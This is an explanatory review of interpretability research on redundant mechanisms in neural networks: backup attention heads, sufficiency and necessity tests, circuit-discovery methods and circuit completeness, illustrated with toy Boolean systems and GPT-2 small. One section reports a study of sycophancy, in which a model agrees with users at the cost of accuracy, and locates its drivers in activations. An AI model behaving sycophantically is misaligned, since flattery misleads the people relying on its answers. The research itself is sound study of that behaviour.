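The dose experiments don't seem to establish that there are only counterweights and no backups. In the backup example, B = X AND NOT A is also a fixed rule, which holds in the intact network and doesn't change when A is ablated. A unit provides redundancy if it supports the right answer when the core provides no signal. In the equation, this support is own_r, the contribution at λ = 0. If own_r is positive, the unit is a partial backup; if it is zero or negative, the unit merely opposes the right answer less when the core's signal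 is removed. The slope γ_r can be negative in both cases, so the seven of ten heads found to be counterweights on the indirect-object task could also be backups.

Ahmad and colleagues limit their main claim to one task and one answer position, and they selected units whose output vocabulary concerns truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. Their argument also implies that the nine-tenths restored in GPT-2 small and the 70 per cent restored in Chinchilla 7B are not on a common scale, because each kind of ablation amounts to a different dose and the dose also varies between prompts.

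### Larger groups, and a search that found no backup

Ablating larger groups can show where redundancy ends. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only a model's weights to calculate how closely each component's output aligns with each later component's input, then used these results to group the attention heads into communities. One community contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers. Ablating it removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, so the heads outside the community could not replace it. This figure alone does not show whether the members duplicate one another or form a chain, because removing the whole group would disrupt copying in either case.

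Wang also deleted a two-dimensional subspace from the running total, which destroyed 82 to 96 per cent of induction in six models. However many heads can do the copying, they apparently depend on a narrow shared channel, which would correspond to N in the three-feature example.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for a backup circuit and found no strong one. They gave four models sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. They subtracted the average score of several hundred nouns for things from that of several hundred nouns for people, and ranked the edges between components by their estimated influence on this difference. Ablating the top 20 edges brought the measure of preserved behaviour below 0.1 in all four models, where 1 is the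 full difference between the two kinds of sentence. Ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. They then deleted these core edges in one test and the whole circuit in another, and searched the rest of the network for a replacement.

This is good evidence against a second complete pathway for this task, but weaker evidence against duplicates further along the same pathway. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer and is probably among the 20. If all the later components rely on it, removing it disables any duplicates along with the originals, just as removing N makes both A and B useless.

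### Sufficient but not necessary directions

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when this makes answers less accurate, uses "redundancy" in a different sense. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish three modes of sycophancy, driven by warmth, by a desire for approval and by avoidance of conflict. They prompted a Gemma 2 model to adopt each mode and identified the directions in its activations that separated the mode from neutral behaviour. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 86 per cent of the behavioural shift for warmth, 98 per cent for approval-seeking and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the output by less than 7 per cent. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly.

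Here "redundant" means that the directions are sufficient, at least for the first two modes, but not necessary. An OR gate would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't identify a second copy. To do that, researchers would have to find another set of directions and show that removing both sets together does more damage than the separate removals predict.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require two mechanisms, is that the removal was incomplete. The researchers removed the directions at one layer and at the last position in the text, but the instruction to behave in a certain way remained in the prompt, so later layers could have retrieved it again. The 7 per cent is also hard to interpret, because 100 per cent on this scale is the disruption caused by zeroing an entire layer. A small share of that might still be a noticeable change in sycophancy.

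### How close the evidence comes to exact overdetermination

Partial backup is well documented, most thoroughly in GPT-2 small, and self-repair of some kind appears in much larger models. Exact simultaneous overdetermination is harder to establish, because each cause has to be enough for the full effect without any further response from the network. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown it in a large language model.

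The name movers and their backups do not meet this standard. Removing the name movers while holding every other component at its original output would take away 2.52 of the 2.57 points of score difference. Almost all of the model's resilience therefore comes from components that change when the name movers are gone. This makes the case much closer to preemption, with backups that are partly active from the start. The compensation is also incomplete, since 0.28 points are still lost. The group of six neurons that tolerates the loss of any one member may not meet the standard either, because this tolerance shows only that any five of the neurons are enough, not that any single one is.

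The choice of measure matters here, as in the additive example. Removing the name movers still leaves "Mary" ahead by an average score difference of 2.29, so an analyst who recorded only which name had the higher average score would conclude that the removal had no effect, as in the two-feature example. An analyst who recorded the scores would see an 11 per cent drop and would underestimate the name movers' direct contribution by a factor of nine.

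## Why tests of sufficiency accept too many features

Ablating A or B alone doesn't reveal its role because the other still produces the behaviour, so an analyst might instead test what each feature can produce by itself. Researchers have at least three experiments for this, all called tests of sufficiency, but they can give different results on the same network.

### Three experiments with one name

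In denoising, a feature passes if its value from the clean prompt restores the behaviour on the corrupted prompt.

Injection sets a feature to a value the researcher chooses, which may differ from the feature's values on both prompts. A common form is steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations.

An isolation test runs the model on the clean prompt and ablates everything except a chosen set of features. This is the usual way to check that a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour by itself.

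The table lists what passes in each of the three systems.

| System | Denoising one feature | Injecting a 1 into one feature | Isolating a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | A, B | A, B | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| Three-feature | none | none | {N, A}, {N, B}, {N, A, B} |
| Backup | A | A, B | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |

In the two-feature example, every experiment finds both causes, which is a clear improvement on ablation. In the three-feature example, denoising A or B alone leaves N at 0, so the output stays off. Denoising N alone also fails, because A and B are both off. Denoising one feature at a time therefore finds none of the three, whereas single ablations found only N. If the analyst holds N on, A and B each pass. Heimersheim and Nanda state the general rule that noising finds every input to an AND gate and no input to an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse.

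In the backup example, denoising gives a different result from injection and isolation. B is off on the clean prompt, so denoising it replaces a 0 with a 0 and has no effect. Injection turns B on, which produces the output. Isolating {B} also produces the output, because ablating A turns B on, even though B contributed nothing to the original run. Isolation lets the remaining features respond to the ablation, while denoising fixes a feature at its recorded value. Denoising is therefore better here for finding what produced the behaviour on this occasion, while the other two experiments show what could have produced it.

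### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

In 1999 Judea Pearl put the contrast between necessity and sufficiency into numbers. For a feature A and an output Y, his two probabilities are:

PN = P(Y would have been 0 if A had been 0, given that A = 1 and Y = 1)

PS = P(Y would have been 1 if A had been 1, given that A = 0 and Y = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to cases where the feature and the behaviour both occurred, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to cases where neither did.

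In the two-feature example, the clean input is the only one where A and Y are both 1. B is also 1 there, so setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1, and PN = 0. The corrupted input is the only one where A and Y are both 0. Setting A to 1 there changes Y to 1, so PS = 1. A feature can therefore have the lowest possible PN and the highest possible PS.

For N in the three-feature example, the values are reversed: PN = 1 and PS = 0. A and B score 0 on both measures there, although the behaviour can't occur without at least one of them. In the backup example, PS is 1 for both A and B, because PS depends on what would happen if B were on, whether or not B ever comes on by itself. Pearl's probability of sufficiency therefore gives the same result as injection and doesn't distinguish the idle backup from the active cause.

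Values between 0 and 1 arise when the inputs vary. Suppose N is on in 30 per cent of the prompts on which A and B are off. Setting A to 1 then produces the behaviour in those prompts, so PS for A rises from 0 to 0.3, even though the wiring from A to the output hasn't changed.

### Duplicates, supersets and late components

Both duplicates should pass a test of sufficiency, because each is enough to produce the behaviour on its own. But if an analyst takes a pass to mean that a feature is the only mechanism, the two results contradict each other.

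White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) deliberately looked for such duplicates in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, but among regions of an image rather than internal features. Their method, CLEAR Image, explains why a classifier labelled a chest X-ray as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A generative network makes a healthy version of the X-ray, and the method divides both versions into matching segments. A segment from the original X-ray counts as a sufficient cause if putting it into the healthy version raises the classifier's probability of disease above 0.99. By this criterion, 17 per cent of the X-rays were overdetermined.

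In one of them, segments 9 and 11 were each sufficient. The method fits a logistic equation, which adds up a score and then converts it into a probability. The healthy version scored −4.9, a probability of about 0.01. Segment 9 added 11.7, raising the score to 6.8, well above the 4.6 needed for a probability of 0.99. White and colleagues point out that a simple linear equation for the probability can't represent two segments that are each sufficient, because each would have to add about 0.99 and the two together would bring the probability to nearly 2.

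The 17 per cent figure needs some caution because it relies on extrapolation. The method fits its equation to diseased X-rays in which it has replaced between one and four segments with healthy ones, then uses the equation to predict whether one diseased segment would be enough in an otherwise healthy image. A direct test would insert the segment into such an image and run the classifier. The method did recover a known structure, though, when the team tried it on artificial images that counted as diseased if they contained a square and also either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse, which is N AND (A OR B) again. In a worked example, the fitted equation correctly made the square necessary but insufficient, and either of the other two shapes enough once the square was there.

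Duplicates are a small part of the excess. In a monotone system, where switching on another feature can never switch the output off, every set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient. If A and B are each sufficient in such a system, and eighteen other features do nothing, then every set containing A or B passes a test by isolation. That is 786,432 of the 1,048,576 possible sets, or three-quarters. Requiring that no member of a set can be dropped would exclude the larger sets, but {A} and {B} would both still pass.

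Real networks are not monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding the negative name movers to a barely sufficient set of heads could make the set fail. Such inhibition limits how many larger sets are sufficient, but this does not help the analyst much. The whole network is still sufficient for its own behaviour, and many sets lie between it and the smallest sufficient ones.

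A late component can also pass a sufficiency test because its activation contains the results of earlier components. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda show that denoising the neuron that responds to both words is enough to restore "Prize". Denoising only the attention head that supplies "Nobel", or only the representation of "Peace", is not enough. The neuron's recorded activation already reflects both words, so copying it also copies the results of the whole circuit. By the same reasoning, denoising any model's last layer at the position where it answers would restore any answer.

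Isolation is stricter in this respect. If the analyst keeps the neuron and ablates the head, the neuron fails because its input is damaged. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about connections between components. Restoring two connections, one from each word, is enough to bring back "Prize", but the circuit has three, and all three must be intact for the behaviour to survive when everything else carries corrupted values. The two restored connections form a cross-section through the circuit, and a circuit with many layers has many cross-sections.

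### Driving a path the model was not using

In the Boolean examples, an injected value is at least one that the feature could take. When researchers intervene on directions in a network's activations, they can create values that no input would produce, even while copying from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

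h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The unit h₃ carries the signal. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h₂ has a strong connection to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

We can patch the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂ by copying the network's position along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. In these two units, the source run has (5, 0) and the other run has (1, 0). Their difference along this diagonal is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input were 5 or if we had patched h₃ instead. The information came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and reached the output through h₂, which the network doesn't use without the patch.

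This differs from preemption because h₂ is not a backup and would stay at 0 if h₃ failed. Sufficiency under such a patch shows only that a path to the output exists and that the researcher found a way to activate it.

The team looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To avoid repeating "John", the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Copying this signal from a prompt with the names in the other order should shift the model towards the wrong name. The researchers trained one direction to produce this shift in the eighth MLP layer, which plays a negligible part in the known circuit, and another in the running total. The table shows the average fall in the score difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the wrong name scored higher.

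| What the researchers patched | Fall in score difference | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, yet patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the score difference. Most of that effect vanished after removal of the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from the output, so a search for an effective direction can exploit a lot of unused variation. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, which suggests that the model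 uses it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, see the result as a discovery about how networks spread information over many units, not as an illusion. They also show that good explanations can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. They apply the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. The direction of h₃ has a disconnected part because some combinations of h₂ and h₃ cancel at the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

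The objection to the test is sound, but the figure of 1.8 depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length. By the same method, the suspect diagonal gives 2.6, more than h₃. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales the part to length one, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, and both patches give the full 5. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out h₃ as the genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the diagonal and h₃.

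Their case therefore rests on GPT-2 small, specifically on the contrast between the whole layer and one direction within it. If the layer passed on the position signal, replacing all its activations should have passed on the other prompt's signal. Makelov and colleagues admit that, in principle, the layer could contain two copies of the signal that cancel, and that patching one direction could separate them. They find this implausible because they expect, from their argument, to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal.

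The two teams also disagree about whether there is an effect to explain. The wrong name came out ahead in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often have several components contributing to one signal, and that three components each shifting the score by half would together reliably change the answer. This seems right for an additive quantity like the score difference, but it supports only a claim about what the direction can do to the output. Finding out whether the model uses the direction requires looking at undisturbed runs. Their proposal to measure how much the connected part normally varies would do this.

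### How fast sufficient explanations multiply

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit on its own, deleting all the other neurons and connections, and found that 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

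A circuit is the part of the network where the computation happens, and an interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. A search in the opposite direction started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. It found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

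As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

These totals do not count redundant mechanisms. The team did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may contain others plus idle parts. XOR also has only four input combinations, which makes the test easy to pass. Still, idle parts do not explain all of the multiplicity, since the two candidate algorithms describe different intermediate steps and both fitted perfectly. Méloux and colleagues add that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

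They also tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers. Combining any of these with the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. This result does not settle whether language models behave similarly, and they accept that their networks differ drastically from language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

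### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found many valid circuits in language models too, but argue that the differences between them are mostly superficial. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth was a mixed control. An automated method found the circuits by deleting a connection whenever this changed the output by less than a set threshold. Three extractions for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

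The circuits looked different, with only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections in the largest model appearing in all three extractions from the same band. But circuits from one extraction did equally well on test data from another. When the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one, the additions helped the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as the condition they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of what the full circuits added to the connections common to all five.

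To check that their method could detect real differences, the team trained small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two routes. In those models, the components specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

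This is good evidence that rare and common words don't have separate copying mechanisms. It also weakens the inference from many circuits to many mechanisms, because repeating the extraction on the same kind of input can produce a different circuit. But it does not show that the model has only one route. Suppose that the three-feature example underlies the task, and that the method returns {N, A} in three conditions and {N, B} in two. Each circuit works perfectly on all inputs, so each transfers perfectly. The part common to all five circuits is {N}, which fails by itself, while the part found in at least three is {N, A}, which recovers full performance. Pythia's largest model shows much the same pattern. The core common to all its circuits retains only 14 per cent of their accuracy, while the majority core retains nearly all of it.

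The two-route control doesn't settle this either, because its routes serve different cues and give different answers, whereas overdetermination involves two routes to the same answer on the same input. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their findings to overdetermination and suggest that the common core shrinks in larger models because those models have more redundant pathways. They say only that the transfer results are consistent with redundancy in the model itself.

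Their measurements also show how much a finding of sufficiency depends on what else the researcher leaves in place. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the discovery method rejected. Keeping them raised the accuracy of the largest model's common core by 85 percentage points. This is the superset problem again, since the researcher names a small set and tests a much larger one. The finding also depends on the replacement values. The circuits performed well while the rest of the network carried activations from a corrupted prompt, but in the larger models they fell to near chance when the researchers set those activations to zero.

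Removing a circuit while leaving everything else intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to under half a per cent for the rest. This could still happen if the model had a second complete pathway that shared a feature with the first. In the three-feature example, removing {N, A} would stop the output even though B still works, because N is removed too. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits would provide specific evidence of redundancy in the model. In the three-feature example, this would mean leaving N in place and removing A alone, B alone, and then both.

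## Testing sets of features instead of single features

An analyst who removes A alone, B alone and then both has tested three sets of features. Only the last test shows that A and B are duplicates. In a system as small as the worked examples, the analyst can test every set and summarise the results in two lists.

### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal cut sets

A minimal sufficient set is a set of features that produces the behaviour by itself but fails to if any member is removed. The analyst tests sufficiency by isolating the set. A minimal cut set is a set of features whose joint removal stops the behaviour, while removing only some of them does not.

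| System | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| Three-feature | {N, A}, {N, B} | {N}, {A, B} |
| Backup | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |

The backup example has the same lists as the two-feature example, so the lists don't distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

Single-feature tests can find only the sets with one member. In the three-feature example, removing features one at a time finds {N} but misses {A, B}. Isolating them one at a time finds nothing, because every minimal sufficient set has two members.

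Listing the minimal sufficient sets and minimal cut sets also distinguishes redundant features from idle ones, which removing one feature at a time can't do. A redundant feature such as A belongs to at least one set of each kind, while an idle feature belongs to none.

### How each list determines the other

In a monotone system, which has no inhibition, an analyst can work out the minimal cut sets from the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. Removing features stops the behaviour exactly when the remaining features don't include a whole minimal sufficient set, which means that at least one member of every minimal sufficient set has been removed. A minimal cut set is a set of features whose removal does this, with no feature that could be left out.

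In the three-feature example, the minimal sufficient sets are {N, A} and {N, B}. Removing N breaks both, so {N} is a cut set. If N stays in place, breaking both requires removing A and B, so {A, B} is also a cut set. The same procedure recovers the sufficient sets from the cut sets. Taking one member from each of {N} and {A, B} gives either {N, A} or {N, B}.

This relation is called duality. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) establish a version of it between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs, and use it to find circuits with stronger guarantees of minimality. Duality also explains why N is a but-for cause, because N belongs to every minimal sufficient set and removing it breaks them all.

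A behaviour can have far more minimal sufficient sets than minimal cut sets. Suppose a behaviour needs ten steps, and each step has its own pair of duplicate features, either of which can carry it out. There are then 1,024 (2^10) minimal sufficient sets, each containing one feature from every pair, but only ten minimal cut sets, one for each pair. A fairly simple mechanism can therefore have many valid circuits.

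Inhibition breaks the duality. Suppose that A drives the output, I suppresses it, and B cancels I:

Y = A AND (B OR NOT I)

In one example, feature A turns an output on, feature I suppresses it, and feature B blocks I. With all three on, the output is 1. A is sufficient by itself, because isolating it also removes I. But removing only B lets I suppress the output, so {B} is a cut set that shares no member with the sufficient set {A}. This breaks the duality under which every cut set shares a member with every sufficient set. GPT-2 small contains attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, so an analyst can't assume that the duality holds there.

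An analyst can use the sufficient sets to predict the behaviour, which occurs whenever every member of at least one set is on. This requires the full list, since someone who knew only {N, A} would not expect the behaviour when N and B were on but A was off. To stop the behaviour, the analyst only has to remove every member of one cut set. Removing N is simpler than removing both A and B, but it may be the worse choice if N also supports behaviours that the analyst wants to keep.

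### Completeness

A circuit can be faithful while leaving out half of a redundant mechanism. Kevin Wang's team, which traced the indirect-object circuit, therefore proposed a further requirement called completeness. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, restate it as the requirement that the circuit and the whole model give similar outputs after any shared knockout. For every set K of components in the circuit:

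output of the circuit without K ≈ output of the model without K

Ordinary faithfulness is the case where K is empty. In the two-feature example, the circuit {A} is faithful because both it and the model give 1. When K = {A}, the circuit gives 0 but the model still gives 1 through B, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit {N, A} in the three-feature example fails in the same way when K = {A}. B makes no difference to the output while A is present, so leaving B out doesn't reduce faithfulness, and a search that rewards small circuits will tend to omit it.

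Testing the full criterion can take a huge number of experiments, because the number of possible knockouts doubles with every component in the circuit. Chen and colleagues, like several teams before them, instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls. This takes one experiment, but it shows only whether the circuit contains a cut set. In the three-feature example, {N, A} passes both tests, because it is faithful and removing it stops the output, but it leaves out B and so fails the full criterion.

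### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues aim to recover the missing duplicates without trying every combination. For each component, they sort the incoming connections, or edges, into AND, OR and ADDER gates. At an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own amount, as in the additive example.

To Heimersheim and Nanda's rule that noising finds the inputs to AND gates and denoising the inputs to OR gates, Chen and colleagues add that both find the inputs to ADDER gates. They then work out what this means for three common ways of finding circuits. Applied to an OR gate with edges from A and B, noising has these results:

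- ACDC, a greedy search, deletes each edge in turn and restores it only if the output changed by more than a threshold. It deletes A's edge without any effect. B's edge is now the only one left, so the search keeps it. In the opposite order, it would keep A's edge.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge while all the others are intact. Neither edge has an effect under that condition, so it finds neither.
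- EdgePruning learns a weight for every edge, with a reward for matching the model and a limit on the number of edges. It keeps one of the two, depending on the weights it started from.

With denoising, the methods recover both edges of an OR gate but recover AND gates only incompletely. Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which they built to implement each gate in turn.

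In a monotone on-off system, greedy noising corrupts as many edges as it can while the behaviour survives, so the edges it keeps form a minimal sufficient set. Greedy denoising restores as many edges as it can while the behaviour stays absent, so the edges it leaves corrupted form a minimal cut set. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the greatest damage needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate.

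They propose running both procedures and comparing the results. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit is an AND edge, one that appears only in the denoising circuit is an OR edge, and one that appears in both is an ADDER edge. They also build a combined circuit by selecting edges based on the sum of their noising and denoising effects, which at most doubles the work.

Comparing the noising and denoising circuits labels both edges of a single OR gate correctly if the analyst estimates each edge's effect separately, as EAP does. Noising then finds neither edge, and denoising finds both. With greedy search, noising keeps one of the two edges, so that edge appears in both circuits and is wrongly labelled ADDER. A greedy comparison will label at least one edge ADDER in any monotone system that contains only AND and OR gates, because every minimal sufficient set shares a member with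 every minimal cut set.

Separate estimates do worse on the three-feature example. Noising finds only N and denoising finds nothing, so N is labelled AND, and the analysis misses A and B. Chen and colleagues assume in their derivations that each gate feeds directly into the output, which excludes an OR gate that feeds an AND gate.

### Tests of the combined circuits in GPT-2 small

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues sorted the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, then removed either one edge or two edges with the same label leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, partly because the method does not give that label to edges with a large effect under noising.

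They then compared the combined circuits with circuits found by noising alone, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Besides the indirect-object task, they used a number task, where the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and a grammatical task, where "Many girls insulted" must be followed by "themselves". Removing a combined circuit generally damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, the method that misses OR gates entirely.

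Combined circuits also varied less from run to run. The team extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. On the indirect-object task, the average count was lower for combined circuits than for noising circuits, by the amount shown in the table.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
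| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The other two tasks gave similar figures. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth down each column to larger circuits containing more OR gates. But circuit size alone could explain the growth, because the reduction relative to the number of edges is roughly constant for EdgePruning, at 8 to 10 per cent, and does not grow for the other two methods. They report only the difference between the two averages, so it is unclear how much variation remains. For EdgePruning, they also average two separately learned sets of weights to form the combined circuit, and averaging would probably make the results more stable even in a model without OR gates.

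The combined circuits are not clearly more faithful than existing circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation that makes the advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate directly. Their theory predicts the result for ACDC and EdgePruning, since one edge from each OR gate is enough for faithfulness. The combined circuits were much more faithful only with EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising.

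The comparison also depends on the sizes chosen for the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues assume that the comparison works best when both circuits have the same number of edges. They support this with a test in which they held the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. But if two circuits are the same size, each must contain the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the assumption forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal, whatever the model contains. The nearly equal numbers that Chen and colleagues report for ACDC may result from this assumption rather than from anything about GPT-2 small.

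In the indirect-object circuit, OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates mostly received edges from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, and one of them combined the three name movers. This agrees with the nearly additive effects that Gong and colleagues measured for those heads, and with Mueller's expectation that multiple causes in networks are generally additive.

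### Why faithfulness can't choose among the circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves for the two-feature example that better measurement of faithfulness would not help. The four candidate circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The analyst gets a candidate's prediction by ablating every feature outside it and computing the output. The candidate's error is how often this prediction differs from the full system's output.

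If a proportion p of inputs are clean, the empty circuit has an error of p, because it always outputs 0. The other three candidates have an error of exactly 0, so we can't use faithfulness to choose among them, even with unlimited data.

A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that describes the whole mechanism, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. The paper shows that no rule that treats the two features alike can break the tie, because swapping the names A and B turns one candidate into the other without changing the system.

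The proof then adds four interventions, which set A or B to 0 or 1, and a candidate has to predict the result of each. Intervening on a feature outside the candidate doesn't change the prediction, because the candidate treats that feature as irrelevant. Suppose half the inputs are clean and the analyst gives equal weight to five tests: the undisturbed run and the four interventions.

| Candidate circuit | Error on undisturbed runs | Average error over all five tests |
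|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |

Two experiments on A are enough to rule out both smaller circuits. Removing A on a clean input rules out {A}, as before. Setting A to 1 on a corrupted input rules out {B}, because the output turns on but would stay at 0 if B were the whole circuit.

Interventions on single features are not always enough, however. Suppose that the three-feature example had a third duplicate, C:

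Y = N AND (A OR B OR C)

The circuit {N, A, B} leaves out C, yet it correctly predicts the result of every intervention on a single feature. On a clean input, removing N stops the output, while removing A, B or C changes nothing. On a corrupted input, switching on any one feature does nothing, because the output needs N and at least one of A, B and C. The analyst has to remove A and B together to expose the omission, because this stops the circuit's output but not the full system's.

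*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows that adding tests can only reduce the number of circuits that fit perfectly. When several still fit, it recommends reporting all of them and stating that any one of them suffices, instead of publishing whichever one the search returned.

### The cost of searching sets

A system with n features has 2ⁿ sets to test. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, and circuits made of edges have many more possible parts.

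Finding one minimal sufficient set takes far fewer tests than listing them all. In a monotone system, an analyst can remove each feature in turn, restoring it only if the behaviour disappears. This takes n tests for n features, but the result depends on the order. In the three-feature example, the analyst finds {N, B} by testing A before B, and {N, A} by testing B first.

Without monotonicity, a search can stop too early. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a model combines the outputs of its components by XOR, which is true when an odd number of them are true. One component supplies the right answer, and two others supply identical signals that cancel each other. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but removing the two cancelling components together leaves a single component that works. Hadad and colleagues call the larger circuit locally minimal.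 Their procedure for finding such a circuit repeats its passes until no single component can be removed, and may need on the order of n² tests. A procedure with a weaker guarantee, that at least one component is indispensable, needs only about log n tests.

### Learning which sets to score

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to take account of sets without testing them all. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it doesn't need a known set of primary heads to start from.

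The method is based on a score for a set of components M. The researcher replaces the activations of M with those from another prompt, holds some later components W at their original values, and lets the rest of the model respond:

score of M given W = original output − output with M replaced and W held fixed

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the components in W witnesses, a term from the literature on actual causation. They average the score over many choices of M and W.

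Witnesses and larger sets solve different problems. Witnesses help in the backup example, where holding B at 0 reveals A's effect. In the two-feature example, B's original value is 1, and holding it there would still hide A's effect, so the score is positive only when M contains both A and B.

Averaging over sets can identify duplicate features. Suppose a system contains two duplicates, A and B, and an idle feature C, and a researcher tests every pair. Replacing A and B together has an effect of 1, and replacing either of the other pairs has no effect. One version of the method described by Vaidyanathan and colleagues takes the average effect for sets containing a feature and subtracts the average for sets of the same size without it. This gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, whereas ablating one feature at a time gives 0 for all three.

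In GPT-2 small, averaging over witnesses reversed the ranking of the name movers and their backups. Without witnesses, the backups as a group scored 0.74 and the name movers scored 0.14. With averaging, the backups scored 0.60 and the name movers, which normally contribute most to the output, scored 1.16.

Sampling enough sets would still be slow in a large model, so the team built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It assigns each attention head a number that determines how often the head is drawn. At each step it draws several sets, scores them, and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring sets become more likely. The sets start large, to detect joint effects, and then shrink, to separate useful heads from those that happened to be drawn with them. This produces a ranking of heads, and the researcher can take as many from the top as they want to form a circuit.

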